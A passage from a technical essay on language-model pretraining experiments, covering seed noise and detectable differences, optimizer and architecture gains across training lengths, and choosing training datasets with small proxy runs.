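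Let σ be the standard deviation of the final loss between seeds, and let the team train each option n times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). By the usual 5% test, a gap counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference to pass that test four times out of five, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest difference the team can reliably detect is

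2.8 × σ × √(2/n).

In the worked example, the team trains a baseline and each of fourteen changes twice. If σ is 0.002 nats, about the upper limit that Huang and colleagues found for their small model, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.0056 nats. It would be 0.0079 nats with one run per option and 0.0040 with four. By the corrected loss formula, about 4.5% more compute would lower the loss of a 1x run by 0.0056 nats, so this design will miss most improvements smaller than that.

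The calculation treats σ as known. Two runs of one option give a very poor estimate of it, but the team can pool the spread within all fifteen pairs. Using this pooled estimate raises the factor only from 2.8 to about 3.0. Extra runs help most when they go to the baseline, because all fourteen comparisons use it. Six more baseline runs lower the detectable difference to 0.0044 nats, while a third run of all fifteen versions takes fifteen more runs and lowers it only to 0.0046.

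If none of the fourteen changes has any effect, on average 0.7 of them will still pass the 5% test. The largest measured gain is also probably due partly to luck, so it will tend to shrink when the team repeats the run. Confirmation runs with new seeds give a fairer estimate.

### Measures that respond early

Loss varies little between seeds, but a team often cares more about what a model can do. The usual benchmark score, the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, is a poor guide for small models. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 30%. If a better dataset raises the right answer to 24% while the wrong answer stays at 30%, the model has improved a great deal but still gets the question wrong, so its score doesn't change.

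The baseline runs in *ArchSpace* show how long this can last. After about 150 billion tokens, well past 1x, the eleven models averaged 24% to 27% on multiple-choice science questions, most of which have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. One model was then trained on another 10.7 billion tokens of different text, less than a tenth of what it had already processed, and its score on the science benchmark SciQ rose from 28% to 80%. The new text probably taught the model to handle the question format, and the model must already have had much of the knowledge.

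The probability the model gives to the right answer responds sooner than accuracy does, because it can rise long before that answer becomes the model's first choice. Researchers often report it as bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the answer in bytes, so lower is better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report both bits per byte and accuracy for three of their settings. The three ranked in the same order by bits per byte on programming as on mathematics, and the worst of them also had the highest validation loss. Yet that setting had the best accuracy on all four multiple-choice tests, with scores between 26% and 30%. The tests cover different subjects and each setting had only one run, so the accuracy scores may reflect a real difference. But a team couldn't safely choose a setting from scores so close to guessing.

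The probability of the right answer also rises when a model learns how such answers are usually worded, which makes wrong answers more probable too. The team should therefore check whether the right answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong ones, and keep accuracy as a second measure for the longer runs, where it is clearly above chance.

### Checks before trusting a result

A team can go through the following checks in order, since a fault in an early one makes the later ones hard to interpret.

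1. Look up the learning rate at the last update of every run. It should have reached the planned final value. If it hasn't, the loss curve lacks the steep drop near the end, and options with low learning rates look better than they are.
2. Work out what share of the run the warm-up took. If it was too long, the shortest runs do worse than the trend of the others predicts. If it was too short, runs with high learning rates fail or show sudden jumps in loss.
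3. Repeat the baseline with half the batch size and the same number of tokens. A loss that falls by more than the seed noise means the batch was too large for the run.
4. Recalculate the weight decay for the new length and batch size, and try it on the baseline. If the loss falls noticeably, the old value came from a run of another length.
5. Run the baseline and the leading change at half and double the learning rate. The rate needs more tuning if the best value is at the edge of the range, or if the order of the two options depends on the rate.
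6. Compare the gap with the smallest difference the seeds can show. When the gap is too small, the order changes with new seeds, or the winner's lead shrinks in the confirmation run.
7. Compare each benchmark score with what guessing would give. Near that level, benchmarks contradict one another without any pattern, while the loss and the probability of the right answer keep the options in a steadier order.

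## How gains from optimizers and architectures change with training length

By tuning carefully and repeating runs, a team can measure how much a change helps at the training length it tested. At the target run's length, the same change may help less, help more, or do harm. The loss formula from the 2022 study gives a simple explanation of how this can happen.

### Faster learning and better use of parameters

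In the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the second term comes from limited model size and the third from limited text. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a size term of 0.357 nats and a text term of 0.356. Training the same model on 2 trillion tokens leaves the size term unchanged but reduces the text term to 0.066.

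An optimizer that gets more out of each token acts like a lower B. It cuts the text term by a fixed fraction, so its gain shrinks as that term shrinks during training. An architecture that uses its parameters better acts like a lower A, and its gain stays the same however long the model trains.

Suppose a team using this 1-billion-parameter model has to choose between a change that cuts B by 10% and one that cuts A by 5%. The last column of the table gives the gain from cutting A as the amount of text the unchanged model would need to reach the same loss.

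| Tokens per parameter | Text term | Gain from 10% lower B | Gain from 5% lower A | Text needed to match 5% lower A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.356 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 1.15 times as much |
| 100 | 0.197 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 1.4 times |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 1.9 times |
| 2,000 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 2.4 times |

At 1x the lower B gains twice as much, and at 1,000 tokens per parameter the lower A does. The two gains are equal when

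0.10 × B/D^β = 0.05 × A/N^α,

which gives

D = (2 × B × N^α / A)^(1/β).

For a model with 1 billion parameters, this is about 130 billion tokens, or 130 per parameter. A team that tested both changes at 1x would choose the wrong one for any target run longer than that.

The crossing's position is much less certain than its existence. With the original 2022 constants, it comes at about 610 tokens per parameter. It also depends on the relative size of the two cuts. If the second change cut A by only 2.5%, the crossing would move from 130 to about 875 tokens per parameter, because the text term would have to halve once more and it shrinks slowly.

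Whether a gain holds up in longer runs also depends on the unit used to measure it. Researchers often report an optimizer's gain as a speedup, meaning how many times as much text the baseline needs to reach the same loss. A 10% cut in B lowers the loss as much as training on 33% more text at every length, so its speedup stays at 1.33, while its gain in nats falls by four fifths between 20 and 2,000 tokens per parameter. The 5% cut in A gives a constant gain in nats, but its speedup rises with training length.

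### Where the formula may fail

The calculation assumes that a change multiplies A or B by the same factor at every size and length and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Real changes can affect both terms and alter the exponents, and even a small change in β matters when the amount of training text varies a hundredfold.

Under the formula, a given cut in A also lowers the loss by the same number of nats at every training length. With the extra exponent that Videau and colleagues fitted to the Farseer runs, the same cut lowers the loss by more as training gets longer. That exponent alone doesn't move the crossing, because two changes still lower the loss equally when they remove the same amount from the sum of the two terms.

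The results for the longest training lengths in the table are also extrapolated. None of the runs used to fit the formula had more than 500 billion tokens, and the last row needs 2 trillion. The formula is useful for identifying which kinds of change are likely to give smaller gains as training gets longer, but using it to predict the size of a particular gain requires measuring that gain at two or more lengths.

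### Eleven optimizers compared

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurements of this kind in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, at 1x, 2x, 4x and 8x (leaving out embeddings when calculating the ratio). They also ran a few of the optimizers at 16x on the two smallest models. All the models had the same 32-layer Llama-style architecture and trained on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They measured the final loss on C4.

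Several of the ten optimizers had been claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW baselines were badly tuned, and found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. They therefore tuned each optimizer separately, starting from settings similar to those its inventors had used. They varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated the process until no change helped.

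They ran a full search for the best settings for the smallest model at all four lengths, and for the 300-million and 520-million models at 1x. They retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between those tests for the two larger models' longer runs. For the 1.2-billion model and the 16x runs, they extrapolated the settings from a fitted trend. They checked the trend by running a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and 1x, where the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 nats of the best.

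The fastest optimizers were all matrix-based. AdamW scales the update of each parameter separately, whereas matrix-based optimizers multiply the gradient of a whole weight matrix by other matrices. Muon reshapes each update so that it has about the same strength in every direction. Soap and Kron build their multipliers from running statistics of past gradients. Wen and colleagues put the best speedups over well-tuned AdamW at about 1.4 times for the smallest model, 1.3 for the next two and 1.1 for the largest.

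The next table shows how much lower the final loss was with Muon than with AdamW, in nats. I calculated the differences from the published losses. The numbers in brackets are training tokens, in billions.

| Parameters | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x | 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 (3) | 0.040 (5) | 0.026 (10) | 0.022 (21) | 0.015 (42) |
| 300 million | 0.040 (6) | 0.023 (12) | 0.015 (24) | 0.011 (48) | 0.010 (96) |
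| 520 million | 0.037 (10) | 0.021 (21) | 0.013 (42) | 0.013 (85) | – |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 (24) | 0.009 (48) | 0.007 (97) | 0.004 (193) | – |

Muon beat AdamW in all eighteen comparisons, so a test at 1x would have ranked them correctly for every longer run, but it would have overstated Muon's gain in those runs. From 1x to 8x, Muon's lead shrank by a factor of about three to five, depending on model size. Under the corrected formula, a lead that came purely from a lower B would shrink by a factor of only 2.1. Part of Muon's advantage therefore looks like an early lead that AdamW closes faster than the formula would suggest.

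For models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 8x the compute-optimal number of tokens, Muon's remaining lead over AdamW is 0.004 nats, hardly larger than the possible tuning error. The lead had no visible effect on benchmarks, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0%. The speedup is measured in tokens, so it excludes the extra arithmetic in each matrix-based update. Wen and colleagues say a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%. If the overhead were close to 10%, a speedup of 1.1 would save almost no time.

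### Model size or amount of text

Each column of the table mixes the effects of model size and training length, because at a fixed ratio a larger model also trains on more text. The smaller gains for larger models within a column therefore don't by themselves show that Muon helps large models less. When models trained on similar amounts of text, Muon's lead was mostly similar across sizes. With 21 to 24 billion tokens, it was 0.022 nats for the smallest model, 0.015 and 0.021 for the next two, and 0.019 for the largest. With 42 to 48 billion, it was between 0.009 and 0.015 at all four sizes. The clearest exception is at 10 to 12 billion tokens, where the 520-million-parameter model gained 0.037 and the smaller ones about 0.025.

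Muon's lead in nats depended mostly on how much text the models were trained on and only slightly on their size. The formula predicts the same for an improvement that lowers B, since the text term doesn't contain N. A proxy model trained at 1x therefore overstates such a gain when the target model is larger, and overstates it further when the target is also trained past 1x, because both differences add training text.

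Interpolation between AdamW's losses suggests that AdamW would have needed about 1.3 times as much text to match Muon with the smallest model at 21 billion tokens, and about 1.2 times as much with the largest at 24 billion. For the largest model, this speedup had fallen to about 1.1 by 193 billion tokens. Model size and training length therefore each seem to account for part of the drop from 1.4 to 1.1 that Wen and colleagues attribute to model size.

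They also fitted separate loss formulas to the AdamW and Muon runs, using sixteen losses in all. The two fits have quite different exponents (for text, 0.28 with AdamW and 0.21 with Muon). They predict that at 7 billion parameters and 1x training length, Muon would end with a loss 0.002 nats higher than AdamW's. That difference is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits (0.003 and 0.005), so Muon could easily end ahead instead.

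Extrapolating to longer training works even worse. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 8x, the fits predicted that Muon would lead by 0.011 nats, but the measured lead was 0.004. At 2,000 tokens per parameter they predicted a lead of 0.025, more than at 1x, although the lead shrank at every step of the actual runs. Five constants fitted to so few runs can describe the measured range well and still be useless for comparing two options far outside it.

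### Changes of rank in longer runs

Muon's advantage over its closest competitors, Soap and Kron, shrank as training got longer. On the smallest model at 1x, Muon's loss was 0.023 nats lower than Soap's and 0.028 lower than Kron's. At 8x, its loss was the same as Soap's and 0.001 higher than Kron's. The same happened with the two middle sizes, and Wen and colleagues conclude that Soap and Kron overtake Muon at about 8x.

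Muon's advantage over Soap and Kron at 1x has disappeared by 8x, but it isn't clear that either one overtakes it. In all the 8x and 16x comparisons on models up to 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues found that Muon was within 0.002 nats of Soap, and of Kron where they ran it. That difference is smaller than the 0.003 nats they required before accepting a new setting. They conjecture that the running statistics kept by Soap and Kron become more useful in long runs.

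A team that compared only these three optimizers at 1x would have chosen Muon because of an advantage that disappears with longer training. Muon might still be a reasonable choice because it is simpler, but its loss at 1x wouldn't be a good reason to choose it.

On the smallest model, Muon's speedup fell from about 1.4 at 1x to 1.3 at 8x, while Kron's rose from about 1.2 to 1.3. Wen and colleagues report that, at the three smaller model sizes, the speedups of matrix-based optimizers grow with the amount of training text. The losses they report support this for Kron and weakly for Soap, but not for Muon.

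Some reversals come from tuning. The study's main text reports that Nesterov AdamW, a variant that uses a look-ahead estimate of the gradient, beat Muon on the smallest model at 16x. But the appendix lists two Muon runs for that setting. The one with the higher learning rate finished at a loss of 3.202, just behind Nesterov AdamW's 3.200, and the one with half that rate finished ahead of both at 3.192.

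A setting chosen in a short run can reverse a result in a longer one, as it did for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. At 1x, Muon did better with a learning rate of 0.008 than with 0.004. At 4x, Muon's loss was 2.793 with the higher rate and 2.780 with the lower one, while AdamW's was 2.787. A team that tuned Muon at 1x and kept the setting would have concluded that AdamW overtakes Muon by 4x.

Comparing optimizers before their runs finish can also mislead. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross, sometimes more than once, while the learning rate was decaying. They also argue that an earlier comparison by Moonshot, which reported a twofold speedup for Muon, set AdamW's learning rate too low and relied partly on models whose learning rate had not fully decayed.

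### A benchmark with a different winner

According to Wen and colleagues, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) reached a different ranking in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, with Mars and AdEMAMix beating Muon. Both are relatives of AdamW that use past gradients more carefully. Mars reduces noise by correcting each gradient using the change since the previous one. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average that can retain information from gradients tens of thousands of updates old.

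Wen and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from batch size. The other team tuned most extensively on 130-million-parameter models with batches of only 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, so methods that average out noise help more. With large batches there is less noise to remove, and Muon's advantage matters more. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference in batch size to hardware. The other team seems to have used one to eight H100 chips, while they used the equivalent of about twelve, and more chips need larger batches to be fully used.

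The batch-size explanation is plausible, but it comes from Wen and colleagues, one of the two teams that disagree, and they call their investigation initial. A decisive test would repeat one team's benchmark with the other's batch size and change nothing else. Batch size also can't be the whole explanation, because the other team used batches of 1 million tokens in its larger experiments, on 720-million-parameter models. Wen and colleagues suggest that tuning explains those results. The best learning rates they found for their 520-million-parameter model were 0.004 to 0.008, while the other team used 0.001 to 0.002. They also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embeddings.

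Batch size also affects how many updates a model receives over a given training length. For a 130-million-parameter model at 1x, 2.6 billion tokens make about 5,000 updates with batches of half a million tokens, 26,000 with batches of 100,000 and 130,000 with batches of 20,000. Two benchmarks can therefore use the same number of tokens per parameter but differ in the number of updates by a factor of about 25. An optimizer that makes rapid progress per update should do best in the run with the fewest updates.

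Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so of the two optimizers, the benchmarks share only Mars. In their runs on the smallest model, Muon's lead over Mars fell from 0.073 nats at 1x to 0.007 at 8x. The disagreement about Mars is thus largest for short runs and fairly small for long ones. In *Survey of Optimizers*, Xu (2026) reviews recent work and finds that rankings change with model size, the ratio of text to parameters, batch size, schedule and the effort spent on tuning. No optimizer in the survey replaces AdamW in every setting.

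### An architectural difference that lasted

Some differences do persist in much longer runs. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) studied how small architectural choices affect a model's ability to use long documents. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same text, in most cases for 140 billion tokens, or about 1x. They then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens of long documents, which developers usually do near the end of training, and tested it on inputs of 32,000 tokens.

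The models differed in four respects, and Bertsch and colleagues took each option from a well-known family of open models:

- how the model rescales its internal vectors, including those that attention compares;
- whether groups of attention heads share keys and values (grouped-query attention), which saves memory when the model is in use;
- whether most layers can look back only 4,096 tokens (sliding-window attention);
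- whether training before the last step used passages of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

Scores on HELMET, a collection of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Most of the design choices did little harm alone but more in combination. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it.

To see whether such differences would fade, Bertsch and colleagues trained two of the architectures much further. At 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion tokens (about 0.5, 1, 2 and 14 times the compute-optimal length for a 7-billion-parameter model), they trained each on the same 10 billion tokens of long documents and tested it. The gap was smallest at 70 billion tokens and stayed fairly consistent from 140 billion onward. They trained the other models to 140 billion tokens because a shorter test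 might have missed some of the differences.

The differences between architectures also persisted with more training on long documents. After 50 billion tokens of this training, the worst architecture still scored lower than the one modelled on Llama 3 did after 1 billion.

This fits the idea that a limit on what the model can represent lasts longer than a difference in learning speed. The formula doesn't strictly apply, since it describes average loss and HELMET measures the use of long documents. The evidence on training length also comes from a single pair of architectures at one model size, but it shows that a run at 1x can be long enough to detect an architectural difference that persists at 14x.

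Judging these models by training loss or ordinary benchmarks would have misled a team. Across the 26 models, the training loss before the long-document step explained only 29% of the variation in HELMET scores, and an average of 16 ordinary benchmarks explained 17%. A team that judged a longer run by its ordinary loss would probably have missed the problem too. The short run worked because Bertsch and colleagues applied the late long-document step to the test models and measured the ability they cared about.

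Some architectural gains disappear with longer training, as the mHC design's small lead did in the longer runs in *Hyperloop Transformers*. Whether a change is to the optimizer or the architecture is therefore only a rough guide to how its effect will change with training length.

### Ruling out what hurts in a short run

Hugging Face concluded from its SmolLM3 ablations that a team can confidently drop a change that hurts at small scale but should train longer before trusting one that helps. This rule saves compute because only changes that help in the first round need a second test. It would be right if every harmful change only raised A or B, because such a change would be worse at every training length.

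The rule fails for changes that make learning slower but use the parameters better. Suppose a change raises B by 10% and lowers A by 5%. In the 1-billion-parameter example, it raises the loss by 0.018 nats at 1x, makes no difference at about 130 tokens per parameter, and lowers the loss by 0.011 nats at 2,000 tokens per parameter. The team would have discarded it after the first test if they had followed the rule.

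The tuning runs of Wen and colleagues include real examples of this. The table shows how several changes affected the final loss of their 130-million-parameter model, compared with AdamW at its chosen settings. A minus sign means the change helped. The second row compares two batch sizes with all other settings the same.

| Change | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon instead of AdamW | −0.065 | −0.040 | −0.026 | −0.022 |
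| 256 sequences per batch instead of 128 | +0.082 | +0.028 | +0.009 | −0.002 |
| Mars instead of AdamW | +0.008 | −0.013 | +0.001 | −0.015 |
| No weight decay | +0.016 | +0.027 | +0.037 | +0.048 |

At 1x, doubling the batch size raised the loss by more than Muon lowered it, but by 8x this penalty had disappeared. Larger batches let a team use more chips at once, so ruling them out after the 1x test would have been a serious mistake. Mars was slightly worse than AdamW at 1x and better at 8x. Its results fluctuate between those two lengths, and each result in this column comes from a single run, so differences of around 0.01 nats should be treated with caution.

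The gain from weight decay was 0.016 nats at 1x and three times as large at 8x. Neither a lower A nor a lower B can produce a gain that grows with training length. Weight decay could be slowing early learning a little and improving the final result, but the runs don't establish the reason.

Two more optimizers give weaker evidence of the same pattern. On the 1.2-billion model, Soap's loss was 0.035 nats higher than AdamW's at 1x but lower at 2x, 4x and 8x. But Wen and colleagues extrapolated Soap's settings for that model, so bad tuning may explain the poor result at 1x. Sophia, which estimates how sharply the loss curves in each direction, tended to do worse than AdamW in small runs and slightly better once either the model or the amount of text grew. Latent feedback is the clearest architectural case. It did worse than the baseline at 1x and better from about 4x, and the difference at both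 ends was well outside the noise.

The rule also doesn't cover changes that appear to make no difference. Hugging Face accepts a change if it brings another benefit, such as faster inference, without hurting performance more than an acceptable amount. Grouped-query attention and sliding windows would easily pass that test on ordinary loss, but Bertsch and colleagues found that together they can ruin a model's ability to use long documents.

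The half of the rule about helpful changes holds up better. Muon was still ahead at 16x, but its lead had shrunk so much that the longer runs were needed to decide whether it was worth the trouble. Hugging Face's own tests ran to about 1.7x and 2.2x, past the point where some of these reversals happen, and its advice adds that longer runs and models closer to the target are always better.

A team can keep most of the rule's savings by considering why a change might hurt before deciding whether to test it again. A change that probably won't have a lasting effect on what the model can learn is fairly safe to drop. Larger batches, stronger regularization and extra computation per token can plausibly slow early learning but help later, so they are worth testing at a second training length before the team rejects them.

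With results at a second length, the team can also measure how quickly a deficit shrinks. Under the corrected formula, if a change only raises B, its deficit shrinks to about 78% of its size each time the amount of training text doubles, but never becomes a gain. A deficit that shrinks much faster suggests that the change has a compensating advantage. From 1x to 2x, the larger batch's deficit fell to about a third of its size and latent feedback's fell to 40%, and both had caught up or moved ahead by 8x. But AdamW's deficit against Muon on the smallest model also shrank quickly at first, to 62% from 1x to 2x, and AdamW was still behind at 16x. A rapidly closing gap is therefore a good reason to train longer, but the team can't predict from it which option will win.

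## When short runs pick the right training data

Short runs are more reliable for comparing datasets than for comparing optimizers. The dataset that does better with a small model usually does better with a larger one too, and it matters less whether the small runs have finished. But a slightly different learning rate can reverse the order of two datasets, and a dataset can do better in a short run even if it has too little text for the target run.

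### Twenty-five datasets at fourteen sizes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to find out how often a small run picks the right dataset. They prepared 25 data recipes, each a different way of choosing and cleaning text. Some are well-known collections such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others leave out code, mix two collections or keep only the highest-scoring pages. On each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size and a planned length of 100 tokens per parameter, or 5x. The project took about 820,000 H100 hours, three times as many GPU hours as SmolLM3's main run.

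The 1-billion-parameter models were the targets. In each of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, the winner was the one whose target models scored higher on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the three seeds. Guessing would pick the winner in half the pairs. Comparing models with 150 million parameters picked it in about 80%, with each run using about 2% of the compute of a target run. The share of pairs predicted correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

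Many of the wrong choices behind the 20% error rate probably involve recipes that score about the same at the target size, and a team loses little by picking the wrong one of those. Some pairs are too close to separate even at that size, where the standard deviation between seeds was as much as 2 percentage points for some recipes on most benchmarks.

How well small runs predict the winner depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs could predict it with 100,000 times less compute than a target run. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, needed much more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained models of the target size did better than guessing. Benchmarks worked well when scores varied little between seeds or when the recipes' scores were far apart.

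Measuring the probability of the right answer helped most with the smallest models. With this measure, runs using 0.01% of the target's compute (about enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens) picked the better recipe in more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks, their predictions were close to chance. At small sizes, the plain probability of the right answer predicted at least as well as measures that also subtract or divide by the probability of wrong answers, and it did better on five of the ten main benchmarks. The other measures caught up only near the target's compute. The plain probability is therefore a good first measure for a team testing datasets on very small models, although part of any rise may come from familiarity with the wording.

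Magnusson and colleagues also tried training several small model sizes on each recipe, fitting a curve to the results and comparing the curves at the target's compute. They tested eight versions of this method, including the standard one, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. None chose recipes better than simply ranking them by single small runs with the same compute. The best versions missed the target's accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, which is too much to distinguish recipes whose accuracies differ by one point. One version fitted the effects of model size and amount of text separately and missed by 65 points. This is probably because every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the fit couldn't separate the two effects.

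Ranking recipes at one size means assuming that none will overtake another between the test and the target. The recipes' curves often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues found it difficult to tell real crossings from noise. Real crossings were probably uncommon over this range, since the simple ranking got 80% of pairs right.

### Unfinished runs and the single ratio

Using partly trained models to choose between data recipes worked as well as using finished models that had taken the same compute. For example, a 300-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion of its planned 30 billion tokens has used about as much compute as a finished 150-million-parameter model. Comparing optimizers before the learning rate has decayed can give the wrong winner. Comparing early probably does less harm here because all 25 data recipes share the same optimizer and schedule, so the missing decay should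 raise their losses by similar amounts.

The partly trained model in this example was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter (roughly 1x), and the finished one on 100 (5x). Within this range, the length of the test run seems to matter less than its total compute. But every target run ended at 100 tokens per parameter, which Magnusson and colleagues list as a limitation. They did not test whether the same recipes would still win at 1,000 tokens per parameter, which is typical for released models of 1 to 10 billion parameters.

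Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that small runs often mislead. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens, on 23 versions of text from Common Crawl. Some versions were filtered or had duplicates removed, and in others a language model had rewritten part or all of the text. Fitting the 2022 loss formula to each version gave different exponents as well as different values of A and B, so the curves of two datasets can cross. The best dataset depended on the scale and on whether compute or text was scarce, and the best share of rewritten text changed as models grew. They therefore recommend comparing fitted curves.

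The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Magnusson and colleagues scored dataset choices for one target, which used about fifty times the compute of their 150-million-parameter test. Ardalani and colleagues looked for changes in the ranking of datasets over a much wider range, and they judged them by loss instead of benchmark scores. Their fits may also be loose, and loosely fitted curves can cross where those of real models wouldn't. Their chart of fitted constants extends down to 10⁻⁴⁵ for the unavoidable part of the loss, which suggests that some fits put it at practically zero.

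They also found that the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by orders of magnitude, so a test at a fixed ratio such as 1x may be close to optimal for one dataset and far from it for another. The size of the difference is doubtful for the same reason as the crossings, but a team comparing very different kinds of text shouldn't assume that twenty tokens per parameter suits them all equally.

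### Rankings that change with the learning rate

Wang and colleagues argue that most tests of datasets, including *DataDecide*, are unfair because they train every small model with the same settings, while the team that trains the target model tunes its settings for the dataset it is given. A fair test should find the dataset that is best after tuning. They ranked 23 data recipes on this basis, tuning the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of models with 774 million and 1 billion parameters separately for each recipe. Including the small models, this took more than 20,000 runs.

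Small changes in the learning rate were enough to change which dataset did better. In one comparison, a 125-million-parameter model was trained on the public dataset DCLM and on a version filtered more strictly for repetitive pages. At the lower of two learning rates, both ordinary for a model of this size, DCLM had the better loss and benchmark scores, but at the slightly higher rate the more strictly filtered version did better on both.

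The mistakes can be large. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of pages that resembled Wikipedia and pages that didn't. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% Wikipedia-like pages looked best. After tuning, it was more than 0.05 nats worse than an even mixture. That gap is bigger than Muon's lead over AdamW in any test at 1.2 billion parameters.

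A single update shows how this can happen. For a small learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−η × a + ½ × η² × b,

where a measures how well the training text's gradient agrees with the validation text's, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along the update. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 100, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 50. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00095 and B by 0.00088. At η = 0.01, A lowers it by 0.0050 and B by 0.0065. A agrees better with the validation text, but its larger curvature term wipes out that advantage once the learning rate exceeds 0.004.

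As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, at about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, so that the second term hardly matters. At ordinary rates, the small models' rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking of the tuned 774-million-parameter models. At very low rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model they tried. For the 1-billion-parameter target, a 125-million-parameter model reached more than 0.95. Results also varied less between seeds at the low rates.

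If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the same order, which is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*. The two studies therefore found similar reliability at ordinary learning rates, although *DataDecide* called it a strong baseline and the other study called it a serious problem. Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.95 means that about 90% of pairs are in the same order, so the lower learning rate would remove roughly half the mistakes.

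However, a model trained this way learns very little. Its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so the quality of the ranking depends on the choice of validation text. The even mixture above won partly because the validation text was a broad collection, of which Wikipedia is a small part. Such a run also can't show whether a dataset teaches skills that appear only after much more training. A team could use very low learning rates to narrow down a long list of datasets and then compare the best few at several ordinary rates.

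Wang and colleagues varied the length of the small runs from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. As long as the learning rate was low, the runs' data rankings had a correlation above 0.85 with those of a tuned 410-million-parameter target. Even shorter runs can be enough. A 70-million-parameter model was due to train for 11,000 updates at 1x. After 3,000 updates, or about 6 tokens per parameter, its ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with that of the 774-million-parameter target. A checkpoint from the middle of warm-up did worse. At ordinary learning rates, the rankings generally kept improving with more training.

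This is good evidence that a short test can be long enough for a target at 1x, the main length in the study. The comparison of lengths seems to have varied only the small model's ratio, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for a target trained fifty times as long. No run repeated any text, which Wang and colleagues think is why the ratio made so little difference.

### Strict filters and repeated text

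A strict filter keeps better text but less of it. In a short run, the smaller amount doesn't matter because training stops before the model has seen all of it. In a long run, the developer has to repeat the text or add pages that the filter removed.

The best filter can depend on compute even before any text is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and varies the share it keeps. Models did best on the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP, and extrapolating from runs of up to 10²² FLOP puts the best share at 30% for 10²³ FLOP. Lack of text can't be the reason for the looser filter, because the top 3% of one of the two collections, which holds 24 trillion tokens, is about 720 billion tokens, and a compute-optimal run at 10²³ FLOP needs only about 580 billion. The researchers think larger models benefit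 more from varied text. Model size and amount of text grew together in these runs, so the results don't show which matters more.

Repetition makes the effect stronger. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and used a popular filter that keeps the best-matching 10%. When models trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, they passed over the filtered set ten times, and filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, or 35 passes, models trained on the unfiltered set did better. The best level of filtering also changed with training length. With 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worst, but with 640 million the order was reversed.

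These numbers don't carry over directly to language models. CLIP learns by comparing each pair with others in the same batch, so doubling the set gives four times as many possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the reversal may come later for larger sets. CLIP models commonly make 30 to 40 passes over their data, while language models rarely make more than three or four.

For language models, the standard reference is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues. They found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that further passes add less and less. They describe this with an effective number of tokens,

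U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With R* = 15, close to their estimate, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text. No amount of repetition can make the text worth more than 16 times its length.

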